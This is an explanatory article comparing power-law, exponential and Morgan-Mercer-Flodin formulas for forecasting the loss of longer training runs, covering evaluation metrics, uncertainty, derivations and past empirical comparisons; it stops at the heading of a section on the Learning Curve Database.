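# Power-law, exponential and Morgan-Mercer-Flodin learning curves: forecasting the loss of longer training runs

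## What a learning curve is and how a forecast from one is tested

A learning curve is a graph of how well a learner performs against how much it has practiced. The idea comes from psychology, where Hermann Ebbinghaus recorded in 1885 how many repetitions a person needs to memorize lists of meaningless syllables. It reached industry in 1936, when the engineer T. Wright noticed that each doubling of the number of aircraft built cut the labor per aircraft by the same fraction. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) follows this history up to today's language models. In machine learning, the curve usually plots a model's error against the amount of training. Most of these curves fall steeply and then flatten, often regularly enough that people fit a formula to the early part and use it to forecast the rest.

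Most people who want these forecasts must commit money or computing time before the results are in. An engineer testing many settings of a model wants to stop the weak runs early. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (Mohr and van Rijn, 2022) calls this early discarding and distinguishes it from early stopping, which ends a run because its own curve has flattened. A medical team deciding how many patients to recruit can fit a curve to pilot data and read off the smallest study that reaches a target accuracy, although *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) warns that the accuracy of such extrapolations varies. A laboratory budgeting a large training run fits a curve to a series of small ones, because it cannot afford to train the large model twice.

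### Two kinds of curve

A model's loss is its average penalty for wrong or unsure answers. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. Training loss is the average over the examples the model learns from, and validation loss is the average over examples kept out of training. A model that memorizes its training examples may lower its training loss while its validation loss rises. The two losses stay close in a run that goes through its text only once, because every batch is new to the model when the software logs the loss.

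A training curve plots loss over the steps, epochs (full passes through the data), tokens or compute of one run. A sample-size curve plots loss over the size of the dataset, and each point comes from a separate model. Both are called learning curves. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, reserve the term for sample-size curves, while many neural-network researchers use it for training curves.

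Mohr and van Rijn point out that, on a fixed dataset, a training curve shows how much a learner can get out of the same examples, however often it revisits them. The level at which the training curve flattens is then a single point on the sample-size curve. There is no reason to expect ten times more steps to help as much as ten times more data. The curve for a run that reads a stream of text once falls somewhere between these two kinds, because the number of examples grows with the number of steps.

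Novikov's model also offers a reason why the shapes can differ. A learner meets situations one at a time and masters each at the first encounter, so its error is the probability that the next situation is new. If K situations are equally common, the error after t encounters is (1 − 1/K)^t, or roughly e^(−t/K), which is an exponential. If the frequencies follow a power law, the error also falls as a power law, because there are always rarer situations left to meet. Repeated optimization on a fixed problem can also produce an exponential, when each step removes a constant share of the remaining error. The model is crude, and Novikov concedes that it leaves out generalization from one situation to another. Still, in this model the shape depends on the material and on what the horizontal axis counts, as well as on the learner.

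Some direct evidence suggests that experience with one kind of curve transfers badly to another. *Extrapolating Learning Curves* (Cazacu, 2025) cites a comparison of two neural networks on extrapolating sample-size curves. The network trained on real sample-size curves beat the one designed for training curves in 78 to 80% of cases.

### From a fit to a forecast

Suppose a run has completed 10,000 of its 50,000 planned steps. The forecaster chooses a formula with a few unknown constants, such as a falling curve whose constants set its height, how fast it falls and its floor. A computer then searches for the constants that best fit the logged losses, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared differences between the formula's values and the logged ones. The last point used in the fit, at step 10,000, is the cutoff. Putting 50,000 into the fitted formula gives the forecast at the horizon,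 which here is five times the cutoff. When the run has finished, the forecaster compares the forecast with the actual loss at that step.

Researchers can test a forecasting method on many finished runs by hiding everything after the cutoff. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with 682 public training runs. Each forecaster received the first 20% of a run and predicted its value at eight later points, from 30% of the run to the end. The paper also varied the cutoff on a subset of the runs. It compared LC-PFN, a neural network trained to continue curves, with a baseline that always used the value at 20% of the run as its prediction for every later point. LC-PFN's error was more than twice the baseline's when it received 5% of the run, 18% smaller when it received 10%, and 48% smaller when it received 20%. A forecasting method's results are therefore hard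 to interpret without the cutoff and horizon.

The formula that fits best before the cutoff may not predict best after it, a warning Mohr and van Rijn credit to Gu and others. A formula with more constants can fit noise in the early points, and two formulas can be nearly identical while the curve is steep but differ widely later. Viering and Loog therefore treat curve fitting as a learning problem, in which some points on the curve must be kept out of the fit to test it.

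### The asymptote

The asymptote is the value that a fitted curve approaches with unlimited training. For loss, it is also called the irreducible loss. It is rarely zero, because no model can predict every next word when the writer could have continued in several ways. Viering and Loog think a curve needs a constant term for it on any challenging real problem.

Estimating that constant from early points is hard, because a curve that falls slowly toward a low asymptote can at first look much like one that falls quickly toward a high asymptote. For example, the curves 1 + 3x^(−0.2) and 2 + 2x^(−0.33) both start at 4 when x = 1 and stay within 0.03 of each other up to x = 8, a difference that ordinary noise can hide. At x = 1,000 their values are 1.75 and 2.20, and their asymptotes are 1 and 2.

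Leaving out the constant, the value at which the loss levels off, also affects the fit. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits the losses of six models from Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes, with and without this constant. The exponent, which sets how fast the loss falls, changes by nearly a factor of two, and the squared error of the fit changes by almost a factor of ten. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found clear scaling laws (formulas linking loss to model size and data) in models as small as 4 million parameters. But they advise using such small models for qualitative conclusions, because extrapolating the loss itself compounds small errors.

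For sample-size curves, averaging the training and validation losses can give an estimate of the asymptote without extrapolation. As a dataset grows, validation loss falls but training loss rises, because more examples are harder to memorize. Viering and Loog report a theoretical result by Amari and Murata in which, for large n, the validation loss is H + d/(2n) and the training loss is H − d/(2n), where n is the number of examples, d the number of parameters and H the best achievable loss. The average of the two is H. Cortes and others used such an average to estimate the asymptote of a neural network, but the method depends on the two losses being equally far from H, which may not be true of a real model.

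### Measures of success

The simplest way to score a forecast is to measure the gap between the predicted loss and the actual loss. The mean absolute error is the average size of these gaps, in the same units as the loss. The mean squared error averages their squares, so a few large misses dominate it. Both errors are hard to interpret without a baseline, because a curve that has flattened is easy to forecast.

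Zhao and colleagues divide each forecaster's absolute error by the error from repeating the last observed value, average these ratios over runs, and subtract the result from one. A score of 0 means the forecaster did no better than repeating the last value, and a score of 1 means its forecasts were perfect. On loss curves, the best curve fitter, LC-PFN, scored 0.62, so its error was on average 38% of the baseline's. The best language model, which could also read the run's settings and code, scored 0.66. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores for its own attempts, the best curve fitter in the main comparison scored 0.13.

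The gain over a naive baseline can be just as small when the curve comes from a small pilot. *In-context learning predicts clinical endpoints from bulk transcriptomes across diseases and platforms* (2026) describes a planning tool that uses pilots of 30 people to forecast a model's accuracy, measured as a correlation, in a full medical study. Over 64 tasks, least-squares extrapolation had an average error of 0.260, only slightly better than the 0.274 from using the pilot's own correlation as the forecast. The tool reduced the error to 0.180 by starting from an estimate of typical curves based on earlier studies.

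Someone choosing among runs cares more about their order than their exact losses. Spearman's rank correlation compares the forecast order with the true order. It is 1 when they agree completely, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. A forecaster that predicts every run's loss 0.2 too low still has a rank correlation of 1, despite its poor absolute error.

A forecast can also be judged by the quality of the decision it leads to. The usual measure is regret, the difference between the loss that resulted from the decision and the best loss available. For example, *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (Schram, Hiller and colleagues, 2026) compares the lowest loss its method reached on a limited budget with the lowest loss that fully training every candidate would have given.

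Zhao and colleagues replayed ten groups of comparable pretraining runs, 85 runs in total, and continued only the run in each group that a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, forecast to finish best. On average, the gap between the chosen run's final loss and the best in its group was no more than 1% of the group's range. Keeping the runs that led at the 20% mark matched this result only if a quarter to a half of the runs were continued. The forecasts saved 33.5% and 42.6% of the training budget in the two collections of runs tested. In fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the forecasts did no better than keeping the leaders. Across the language models tested, forecasting skill was only weakly related to budget saved, with a rank correlation of 0.23.

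For sample-size curves, too, fitted formulas often fail to beat simply choosing the algorithm with the best last observed value, as Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) note in *LCDB 1.1*, a database of such curves.

All of these measures treat the forecast as a single number. When the forecast is a probability distribution, the log-likelihood scores it by the logarithm of its probability density at the actual outcome. Suppose three forecasters all predict a loss of 3.0, with normal distributions whose standard deviations are 0.02, 0.1 and 1, and the loss turns out to be 3.1. Their absolute errors are identical, but their log-likelihoods are about −9.5, 0.9 and −0.9. Compared with the second forecaster, the log-likelihood penalizes the overconfident first one heavily and the vague third one a little.

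### Where the uncertainty comes from

Part of the uncertainty is noise in the points. The same model trained again from another random start, or on another sample of the same size, ends at a slightly different loss. Averaging repeated runs reduces this noise, but it doesn't correct errors caused by careless tuning. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 settings at each model size, they could see no scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

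A forecast can also be wrong because of its constants, even when the formula is right. If a power-law fit is correct at the cutoff but its exponent is off by 0.05, the forecast of the loss above the asymptote is off by about 12% at ten times the cutoff and by about 41% at a thousand times. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much the constants can vary in a formula that adds power laws to an asymptote. On synthetic data, two sets of constants both fitted to within 1% of the optimum, but far beyond the data their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. On four series of real models, the estimates from fits at least as close as the one returned by the standard procedure differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread comes from the standard search stopping short of the best fit, but the synthetic case shows that a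 better search would not remove all of it.

Statistical methods are weakest at handling the choice of formula. Mohr and van Rijn give the example of four noiseless points that no inverse power law can pass through. Error ranges calculated from the noise would have zero width, yet the fitted curve would be wrong even at the points already known. In practice, Yan and colleagues found that about 14% of their curves significantly violate the assumption of steady improvement with diminishing returns, which is built into most formulas. Even a good fit does not prove the formula right, because different mechanisms can generate curves of the same shape, as Novikov shows.

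Several methods express some of this uncertainty as a distribution. A Bayesian posterior is a probability distribution over a formula's constants that combines what seemed plausible beforehand with how well each set of constants fits the observed points. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, which gives a mean forecast and a variance at every point. A deep ensemble consists of several neural networks trained from different random starts, and the disagreement among their forecasts is used as a measure of uncertainty. The range each method gives depends on its assumptions. For example, *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) draws a 90% band around an extrapolated power law, taking both the power law and its asymptote as given, and notes that estimating the asymptote would add uncertainty.

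Such ranges should be believed only if they are calibrated, meaning that their stated frequencies match the actual ones. If a method issues a hundred 90% intervals, about ninety of them should contain the value that the run later reaches. If only sixty do, the method is overconfident. Testing calibration requires many finished curves, because a single forecast can't show how often the intervals are right. Very wide intervals can be perfectly calibrated but useless, which is a reason to also report the log-likelihood or the average error. The clinical planning tool bases its 80% intervals on the errors it made on earlier groups of patients, which is a sensible way to get realistic widths if the new study resembles the old ones.

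## The three formulas and what each says about longer training

Viering and Loog list fourteen formulas that researchers have fitted to learning curves, the Weibull curve among them. Three are enough to show how much the choice matters. The power law and the exponential are about the simplest curves that fall toward an asymptote above zero, and the Morgan-Mercer-Flodin formula (MMF) adds a starting value. In the notation of Schram and colleagues, with x for the amount of training, they are:

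| | Loss | Value at x = 0 | Asymptote | Slope of log(loss − c) against log x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | a x^(−b) + c | infinite | c | −b |
| Exponential | a exp(−bx) + c | a + c | c | −bx |
| MMF | (ab + c x^d)/(b + x^d) | a | c | −d x^d/(b + x^d) |

Only c has the same meaning in every row. The loss minus c is the excess loss, the part that longer training can still remove. The last column shows how quickly longer training removes it. A slope of −0.5 means that 1% more training removes about 0.5% of the excess loss. For a power law, the slope is constant. For an exponential, it steepens in proportion to x. For MMF, it starts at zero, steepens, and levels off at −d.

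### The power law

In a power law, a is the excess loss at x = 1, so its value depends on whether x is measured in steps or thousands of steps. The exponent b has no units. With b = 0.5, each doubling of training multiplies the excess loss by 0.71, so halving the excess loss takes four times as much training. With b = 0.1, halving it takes 1,024 times as much.

Progress slows because the rate of improvement depends steeply on how far the loss can still fall. Differentiating the formula shows that the loss falls at a rate proportional to the excess loss raised to the power 1 + 1/b. For b = 0.5 this power is 3, so when the excess loss has halved, each further step lowers the loss only one-eighth as much as before.

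The power law gives an infinite loss at the start of training. A forecaster can leave out the earliest points, or add a shift s and fit a(x + s)^(−b) + c. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* also adds a shift, using t + 1 in place of t, to keep a probability from exceeding 1. Without the shift, a probability that follows t^(−0.1) would be 1.07 at t = 0.5.

*Learning Curves* (Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, 1993) used a power law with an asymptote to decide whether to give a neural network a long training run. In the table's notation, with n for the number of training examples, it modeled the test error as c + a n^(−b) and the training error as c − a n^(−b). Their average is c, the estimate of the asymptote described earlier. Their difference is 2a n^(−b), which is a straight line with slope −b on logarithmic axes and gives a and b. Results from small training sets are enough to estimate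 all three constants.

The network was an enlarged version of LeNet, which reads handwritten digits, and training it on all 60,000 examples would take three weeks. The method used three smaller training sets to predict a test error less than half that of the original LeNet. The group went ahead with the training, and the measured error agreed well with the forecast. This was only one forecast on one network, though the same pattern appeared with simpler classifiers. The fitted exponents agreed with a theoretical range of 1/2 to 1, and harder tasks had a higher asymptote and a smaller exponent.

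Viering and Loog describe later experiments by Hestness and others on larger networks, in which error fell much more slowly as the amount of data increased. The exponents ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 across translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition. Halving the excess error takes about seven times as much data at an exponent of 0.35, and about 20,000 times as much at 0.07. The exponent depended mostly on the subject area, while the choice of network and training algorithm mainly changed the multiplier a. Viering and Loog object that Hestness and others tried no competing formula and didn't report how well the power law fitted, and they treat it as only a good candidate.

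Scaling laws for language models often contain two power laws, one in the number of parameters N and one in the number of training tokens D:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

If this formula also holds within a single run, where N is fixed, the training curve is a power law in D with the asymptote c = E + A/N^α. A larger model would then reduce the A/N^α part of c, but no model could reduce E.

### The exponential

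In an exponential, a is the excess loss at x = 0 and b is a rate per unit of training. The excess loss halves every 0.69/b units, however small it has already become, so after ten half-lives less than a thousandth of the initial excess remains. An exponential forecast for a distant horizon is therefore nearly equal to the fitted asymptote c, and any error in c produces a nearly equal error in the forecast.

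*Learning to explore the structure of kinematic objects in a virtual environment*, a study of human practice, contrasts exponential and power-law learning by their relative learning rate, the share of the remaining improvement gained on each trial. An exponential learner might gain 20% of what is left on every trial. In the table's notation, the relative rate is b for an exponential and b/x for a power law. Under a power law, the share gained at the hundredth unit of training is therefore a tenth of the share gained at the tenth.

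The exponential is the older default in the study of learning. The psychologist Clark Hull used it in 1943 to describe how a habit grows with repeated reward, and Novikov counts about a dozen twentieth-century models, based on chemical kinetics, radioactive decay or control engineering, that lead to it. All of them assume or imply that the rate of improvement is proportional to how much improvement remains. In machine learning, *Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (Swersky, Snoek and Adams, 2014) presents a method for pausing and resuming training runs that assumes training loss decays roughly exponentially toward an unknown final value. The method's mathematics also allows a slower tail than an exponential, as derived in the section on averages below.

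### The Morgan-Mercer-Flodin formula

Morgan, Mercer and Flodin published their formula in 1975 to describe how an animal's response to a nutrient, such as growth, depends on the amount in its diet. Growth rises from the level without the nutrient and flattens once the animal has enough. *The Quantitative Nutrient-Response Relationship* (Mercer, 1982) derives this kind of curve from chemistry. The nutrient binds to large molecules in the body, this binding saturates, and the response is proportional to it. If the share of occupied molecules at dose x is x^d/(b + x^d), a response that runs from a to c in proportion to that share has exactly the MMF form.

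Gu, Hu and Liu (2001) brought the formula to machine learning in *Modelling Classification Performance for Large Data Sets*, as one of several candidates for sample-size curves. Nothing in a neural network corresponds to the binding, so the chemical argument for the formula does not apply there. It has to be judged by how well it fits and forecasts.

The original form hides what the constants do. Adding and subtracting cb in the numerator gives

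(ab + c x^d)/(b + x^d) = [c(b + x^d) + (a − c)b]/(b + x^d) = c + (a − c)/(1 + x^d/b)

At x = 0 the fraction x^d/b is zero and the loss is a. As x grows, the denominator grows without limit and the loss approaches c. The loss is exactly halfway between a and c when x^d = b, or x = b^(1/d), so for a given d, b determines when the loss falls.

Against log x the curve is S-shaped. Writing u for ln x and u₀ for the logarithm of the halfway point turns x^d/b into e^(d(u − u₀)), and the formula becomes

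loss = c + (a − c)/(1 + e^(d(u − u₀)))

This is the logistic curve, which is symmetrical about u₀ and has a flat start, a steep middle and a flat end. The constant d sets how steep the middle is. On a linear axis, the curve is S-shaped only if d is greater than 1. Otherwise the loss falls fastest at the beginning, and the curve looks much like a shifted power law.

The tail follows from the same rewriting. Once x^d is much larger than b, the 1 in the denominator no longer matters, and the loss is approximately

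c + (a − c) b x^(−d)

This is a power law with exponent d. The end of the S looks flat only because the plot covers the whole fall from a to c, and the excess loss continues to shrink by the same factor with every doubling of training length. MMF also contains the power law as a limiting case. If a rises without bound while (a − c)b stays fixed, the flat start moves off to the left and only the power-law tail remains.

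In the MMF formula, the same constant d controls both how steeply the loss falls early on and the exponent of the tail, so an unusual start to a run can distort the forecast of its final loss.

### One set of points, several forecasts

Suppose x counts thousands of training steps, and a run has a loss of 4.0 at x = 1, 3.0 at x = 4 and 2.5 at x = 16. Three curves pass through all three points, apart from rounding in the constants:

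- power law: 2 + 2x^(−0.5)
- exponential: 2.167 exp(−0.363x) + 2.494
- MMF: a = 10.8, b = 0.277, c = 2.114, d = 0.644

Their values at other points are:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 160 | unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | infinite | 4.00 | 3.41 | 3.00 | 2.71 | 2.50 | 2.35 | 2.16 | 2.00 |
| Exponential | 4.66 | 4.00 | 3.54 | 3.00 | 2.61 | 2.50 | 2.49 | 2.49 | 2.49 |
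| MMF | 10.80 | 4.00 | 3.42 | 3.00 | 2.70 | 2.50 | 2.36 | 2.20 | 2.11 |

At ten times the cutoff, the power law predicts a further fall in loss of 0.34, and the exponential predicts a fall of less than 0.01. Both curves fit perfectly, yet someone deciding whether to pay for the longer run would reach opposite conclusions depending on which one they used.

The perfect fits are not evidence for either formula, because the power law and the exponential each have three constants, just enough to pass through three points that fall and flatten in this way. The usual visual check is to plot the logarithm of the excess loss, which gives a straight line against log x for a power law and against x for an exponential. The check can't separate the two here, because the excess loss depends on c, which nobody has observed. Subtracting 2 from the three losses leaves 2, 1 and 0.5, which lie on a perfect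 line in the first plot, and subtracting 2.4935 leaves 1.5065, 0.5065 and 0.0065, which lie on a perfect line in the second.

More observations would help distinguish the exponential from the power law. Between the three existing observations, the two curves differ by as much as 0.13 at x = 2 and 0.10 at x = 8, a difference that would be visible in a dense training log with fairly little noise. A single extra observation at x = 32 would also separate them clearly. The power law and MMF are harder to tell apart because they stay within about 0.01 of each other from x = 1 to x = 16. They differ substantially only before the first point, where MMF bends toward its starting value, and far beyond the last one. Their forecasts at x = 160 are 0.05 apart and their asymptotes 0.11 apart.

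MMF has four constants, so three points cannot determine it. The example fixes a at 10.8, the loss of a language model that gives equal probability to each of about 49,000 tokens, since ln 49,000 ≈ 10.8. This is a reasonable guess at the loss of an untrained model. Other starting values fit the same three points equally well:

| Start value a | Exponent d | Asymptote c | Forecast at x = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
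| 4.5 | 1.50 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 2.25 | 2.28 |
| 10.8 | 0.64 | 2.11 | 2.20 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 2.06 | 2.18 |
| unlimited | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.16 |

As a approaches 4, the forecast approaches 2.50. With a free starting value, MMF alone can therefore produce any forecast from just above the power law's to just above the exponential's. The extra constant is harmless only if the forecaster knows the starting loss or has enough early points to estimate it. Even then, the starting value still affects the tail. Changing the assumed start from 6 to 20 lowers the tail's exponent from 0.90 to 0.56, with the same observed losses.

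### Reasons to expect one tail or the other

If early points don't show which tail a curve will have, a forecaster might be able to predict it from how often different situations occur. In Novikov's model, the learning curve is exponential when all situations are equally common and a power law when their frequencies follow a power law. Many real collections are closer to the second case. For example, the linguist George Zipf found that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, a pattern now called Zipf's law.

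To find the exponent of the curve, let the k-th most common situation have a probability proportional to k^(−(1+s)), where s is a positive constant. After n examples, the learner has probably met every situation whose probability is well above 1/n. That covers the ranks up to roughly K = n^(1/(1+s)). The probabilities of all rarer situations add up to something proportional to K^(−s), so the error falls in proportion to

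n^(−s/(1+s))

The exponent is 1/2 when s = 1, 1/3 when s = 0.5 and 0.09 when s = 0.1. The closer s is to zero, the more of the total lies in rare situations and the slower the learning. Novikov proves the result exactly and notes that researchers on neural networks derived the same exponent independently. In their version, small units of skill take the place of situations, and a network learns first the skills that the training text requires most often.

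The argument depends on an endless supply of rarer situations, but any real supply is finite. When only the rarest situation remains to be encountered, the error falls exponentially again, at a rate set by that situation's probability. A power law can therefore describe the whole observed range accurately even if the error falls exponentially later in training.

Even a single simple learner can have either tail. The nearest-neighbor classifier labels a new case by copying the label of the most similar training example. Suppose there are two equally common classes, far apart from each other. The classifier then errs only if all n training examples happen to come from the wrong class, which has probability 2^(−n). This is an exponential. Viering and Loog compare it with a problem in which the classes overlap: the input is a random number x between 0 and 1, and the probability of the first class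 is x. The error there is

1/3 + (3n + 5)/(2(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3))

For large n the second term is close to 1.5/n², a power law with exponent 2. The algorithm is the same in both problems, so the overlap alone changes the tail. Experiments with neural networks on four artificial problems gave broadly similar results. The two problems with yes-or-no inputs gave exponential curves and the two with continuous inputs gave power laws, although the difference in fit was not always clear.

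These arguments concern sample-size curves. A training curve on a fixed dataset shows instead how fast an algorithm approaches the minimum of the loss. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If the loss surface is a bowl that curves upward in every direction by at least some minimum amount, each step removes at least a fixed share of the excess loss, so the curve falls at least as fast as an exponential. Without this minimum curvature, the curve is only guaranteed to fall as fast as a power law, such as 1/t after t steps. Neural networks have many nearly flat directions, so the exponential guarantee is hard to rely on.

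The learning-rate schedule also affects the shape of the curve. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, so its direction is noisy. According to Novikov, if the loss is bowl-shaped and the step size is constant, the expected loss falls exponentially to a floor above the minimum, and the height of this floor is proportional to the step size. If the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/t, the floor disappears and the excess loss falls as 1/t. The same model and dataset can therefore produce an exponential tail under one schedule and a power-law tail under another. The asymptote of a run at a constant learning rate may also lie above the loss the same model could reach if the rate were lowered.

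### Averages of exponentials

A power law can also arise when every part of the learner improves exponentially. Suppose the excess loss is an average of many parts, each of which decays as e^(−λx) with its own rate λ. Suppose further that the rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions for positive numbers, with density

ψ(λ) = β^α λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ)/Γ(α)

Here α and β are positive constants, and Γ(α) is the number that makes the total probability 1. The average rate is α/β. With integrals running from zero to infinity, the average of the decaying parts is

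∫ e^(−λx) ψ(λ) dλ = (β^α/Γ(α)) ∫ λ^(α−1) e^(−(x+β)λ) dλ

Substituting u = (x + β)λ turns the integral on the right into Γ(α)/(x + β)^α. The factor Γ(α) cancels, leaving

(β/(x + β))^α = (1 + x/β)^(−α)

This is exactly a power law with exponent α and a shift of β. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, the average rate is 0.5. A single exponential with that rate would be almost zero by x = 99, but the average of the parts is still at 10% of its starting value.

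This happens because the fast parts disappear first. By the time training has reached x, most of what remains belongs to slow parts, and its average decay rate has dropped from α/β to α/(x + β). The tail therefore depends on how many parts have rates close to zero. If every part decays at or above some positive minimum rate, the average has an exponential tail. This is always the case when there are finitely many parts.

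The start of such a curve can mislead in the other direction, because while x is small compared with β, the formula is close to an ordinary exponential, e^(−αx/β). If α is large, so that the rates are similar to one another, this phase can cover most of the fall. With α = β = 5, the curve is at 0.40 when x = 1, against 0.37 for a single exponential with the same average rate. At x = 20 the curve is at 0.0003 and the exponential at 0.000000002. Both values are close to zero, so using the exponential here would add little absolute error to a forecast.

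In gradient descent near a minimum, for example, the loss splits into independent directions, and the error in each decays exponentially at a rate set by the curvature in that direction. Novikov shows that if the initial error is spread over these curvatures according to a gamma distribution, the training curve is exactly the shifted power law above. A real network's curvatures may not follow that distribution, but a wide spread with many nearly flat directions is enough to make the loss fall more slowly late in training.

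Swersky and colleagues used the same integral to build a Gaussian process for training curves. Such a process needs a covariance function, which specifies how closely the values at two times t and t′ vary together. They averaged e^(−λt) e^(−λt′) over gamma-distributed rates and obtained

(β/(t + t′ + β))^α

Schram and colleagues also use this function, which they call an exponential decay kernel because it is built by averaging decaying exponentials. Setting t′ = t gives the variance at a single time, (β/(2t + β))^α, so a curve's typical distance from its final value shrinks roughly as t^(−α/2). This is a power law, so the forecasts flatten much later than the kernel's name suggests.

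### The dispute over the power law of practice

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether such averaging explains their best-known learning curve, the power law of practice, which relates the time people need for a task to the number of times they have practiced it. In *Human learning*, Newell, Mayer-Kress and Liu discuss how the law became accepted after A. Newell and Rosenbloom proposed it in 1981 as the ubiquitous law of learning. The paper contrasts it with a sum of exponentials on several time scales.

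The main challenge to the power law came in 2000, when Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort reanalyzed 40 sets of data from 24 skill-learning experiments, with 475 participants in all. Earlier researchers had mostly fitted curves to group averages, but Heathcote and his colleagues also fitted each person separately. According to *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, the exponential fit better in more than 80% of individual cases, and averaging biased the result toward the power law. As the derivation above shows, if each person improves exponentially but at a different rate, the group average can be a power law that describes nobody in the group.

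That paper found the same pattern in its own data on how people forget a sensation of balance. For individuals, the typical error of a power-law fit was on average 31% larger than that of an exponential fit, but the difference was negligible when a single curve was fitted to all 921 measurements.

Most power-law fits had left out the constant for the asymptote, a second source of bias that Anderson (1999) mentions and Heathcote and Mewhort had noticed earlier. Leaving it out puts the exponential at a disadvantage, because response times level off well above zero and an exponential without the constant soon falls close to zero. A power law without it falls slowly enough to resemble the plateau. When both formulas include the constant, the exponential may fit better.

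*Refining the Law of Practice* (2018) accepts much of the criticism and calls the early support for the power law an artifact of averaging over participants. But it also questions the assumption, shared by the power law and the exponential, that improvement is fastest at the start. Its formula allows for an initial delay, so that learning is slow, then faster, then slow again. A delayed exponential did best in a clear majority of the tasks examined.

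However, Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, found that several power laws joined end to end fitted individual curves significantly better than one, even after a correction for the extra constants. They analyzed 25,280 curves, each with 500 measurements of performance on one of four cognitive tasks. Performance often dipped briefly at a join and then improved beyond its previous level, as one would expect if people had switched to a better strategy. This comparison doesn't test the exponential, but it suggests that the smoothness of the group curve comes partly from averaging, whichever formula describes the pieces.

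A power law produced by averaging can still be a real property of one person. In one explanation of forgetting, due to Sikström, a single memory depends on several traces, each fading exponentially at its own rate, so the averaging happens within that person's memory.

A neural network's loss is closer to this second case. The model learns some examples early and others late, and the forecaster wants to predict the average loss over all of them. That forecast is equally good whether or not each example's own loss falls exponentially. The psychologists' warning applies when someone averages the curves of several runs, fits a formula to the average, and uses that formula to predict a single run.

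### What learning theory can prove

Some researchers have cited the classic guarantees of statistical learning theory as a reason to expect power-law curves, because the guarantees have this form. For a class of possible prediction rules, the theory gives an upper bound on how far the error exceeds that of the best rule in the class. This bound shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, or nearly as fast as 1/n if some rule in the class is perfect.

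Viering and Loog explain why this doesn't follow. The bound must hold for the worst possible problem at each n, and that problem may change with n. A learning curve describes one fixed problem, so it must stay below the bound but may fall much faster, even exponentially, as in the nearest-neighbor example.

Related results do offer a reason for small exponents. Suppose the quantity to predict is a smooth function of m input variables, and all one knows about it is that it has s derivatives. The best rate that any method can guarantee is then

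n^(−2s/(2s + m))

With s = 1, halving the error takes four times as much data for two variables (exponent 1/2) and 64 times as much for ten (exponent 1/6). Images and text have thousands of variables, so learning at this rate would be hopeless. Novikov notes that deep networks avoid the slowest rates when the function is built up from simpler ones.

As Viering and Loog report, Bousquet and others proved that on a fixed problem, a learner that is optimal for its class of rules can have only three kinds of learning curve: exponential, power-law or arbitrarily slow. The theorem covers the realizable case, in which the class contains a rule that makes no errors. Arbitrarily slow means that no rate of improvement, however modest, holds for every problem. Which kind applies depends on properties of the class other than its Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, the standard measure of its complexity. Very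 broad classes, such as the class of all measurable functions, belong to the slowest group.

Language modeling is outside the realizable case, because no rule predicts every next word, and no one has proved that practical networks are optimal learners in the theorem's sense. The theorem therefore does not determine which formula fits a language model's loss. It does show that not every learning curve has a power-law tail, since some of the best possible learners have exponential curves.

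## Curves over dataset size: which formula forecasts best

Learning theory does not determine which formula to use, so researchers have compared the candidates on measured curves. They have done this for sample-size curves since the 1990s and have disagreed about which formula is best. Much of the disagreement comes from study design, in particular whether researchers scored the formulas on their fit to the observed points or on their forecasts beyond them.

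### The first comparisons

In 1999, Frey and Fisher measured how the error of decision trees falls with more data. A decision tree classifies a case through a series of questions about its features. They compared four formulas with two constants each: a pure power law, an exponential without an asymptote, a logarithm and a straight line. Viering and Loog report that the pure power law fit best on 12 of 14 datasets. None of the four formulas can level off at an error above zero, so the result is weak evidence about the curve's shape at large dataset sizes. Leaving out the asymptote also favors the power law over the exponential, as it did in the early studies of human practice.

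Two later studies used the same four formulas. Last (2007) also preferred the power law for decision trees. Singh tested a wider range of learners on four datasets and found that the logarithm fit best. Viering and Loog distrust that result because a logarithm falls without limit, but an error rate can't go below zero.

Gu, Hu and Liu, who introduced MMF to machine learning, tested how well six formulas fit and forecast learning curves. They used decision trees and logistic regression on eight datasets, larger than those Frey and Fisher used. The formulas included a power law with an asymptote, MMF and the Weibull curve, but no plain exponential. The power law with an asymptote forecast best overall, even though MMF and Weibull each have one more constant.

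Kolachina and others (2012) studied machine translation in 30 settings. They measured quality by the BLEU score, which compares a translation with human ones. The score rises with more data, so the formulas have to be flipped to describe a rising curve. They also preferred the three-constant power law, over a shifted power law and exponentials with three and four constants. Viering and Loog, who report this preference, don't say whether it is based on how well the formulas fit the observed scores or how well they forecast new ones.

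The best evidence for the exponential comes from Brumen and others (2014), who ran C4.5, a decision-tree algorithm, on 121 datasets. They compared four formulas: a straight line, a logarithm, and a power law and an exponential that each had an asymptote. At least one formula fit well in 86 cases. The exponential had the lowest mean squared error in 64 cases and the power law in 13, and the exponential's lead was statistically significant across the datasets. Viering and Loog accept this as strong evidence against the power law in some settings. However, Brumen and others measured error only on the points used for fitting, so they showed that an exponential can describe the observed part of such a curve but did not test how well it predicts the rest.

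### The Learning Curve Database

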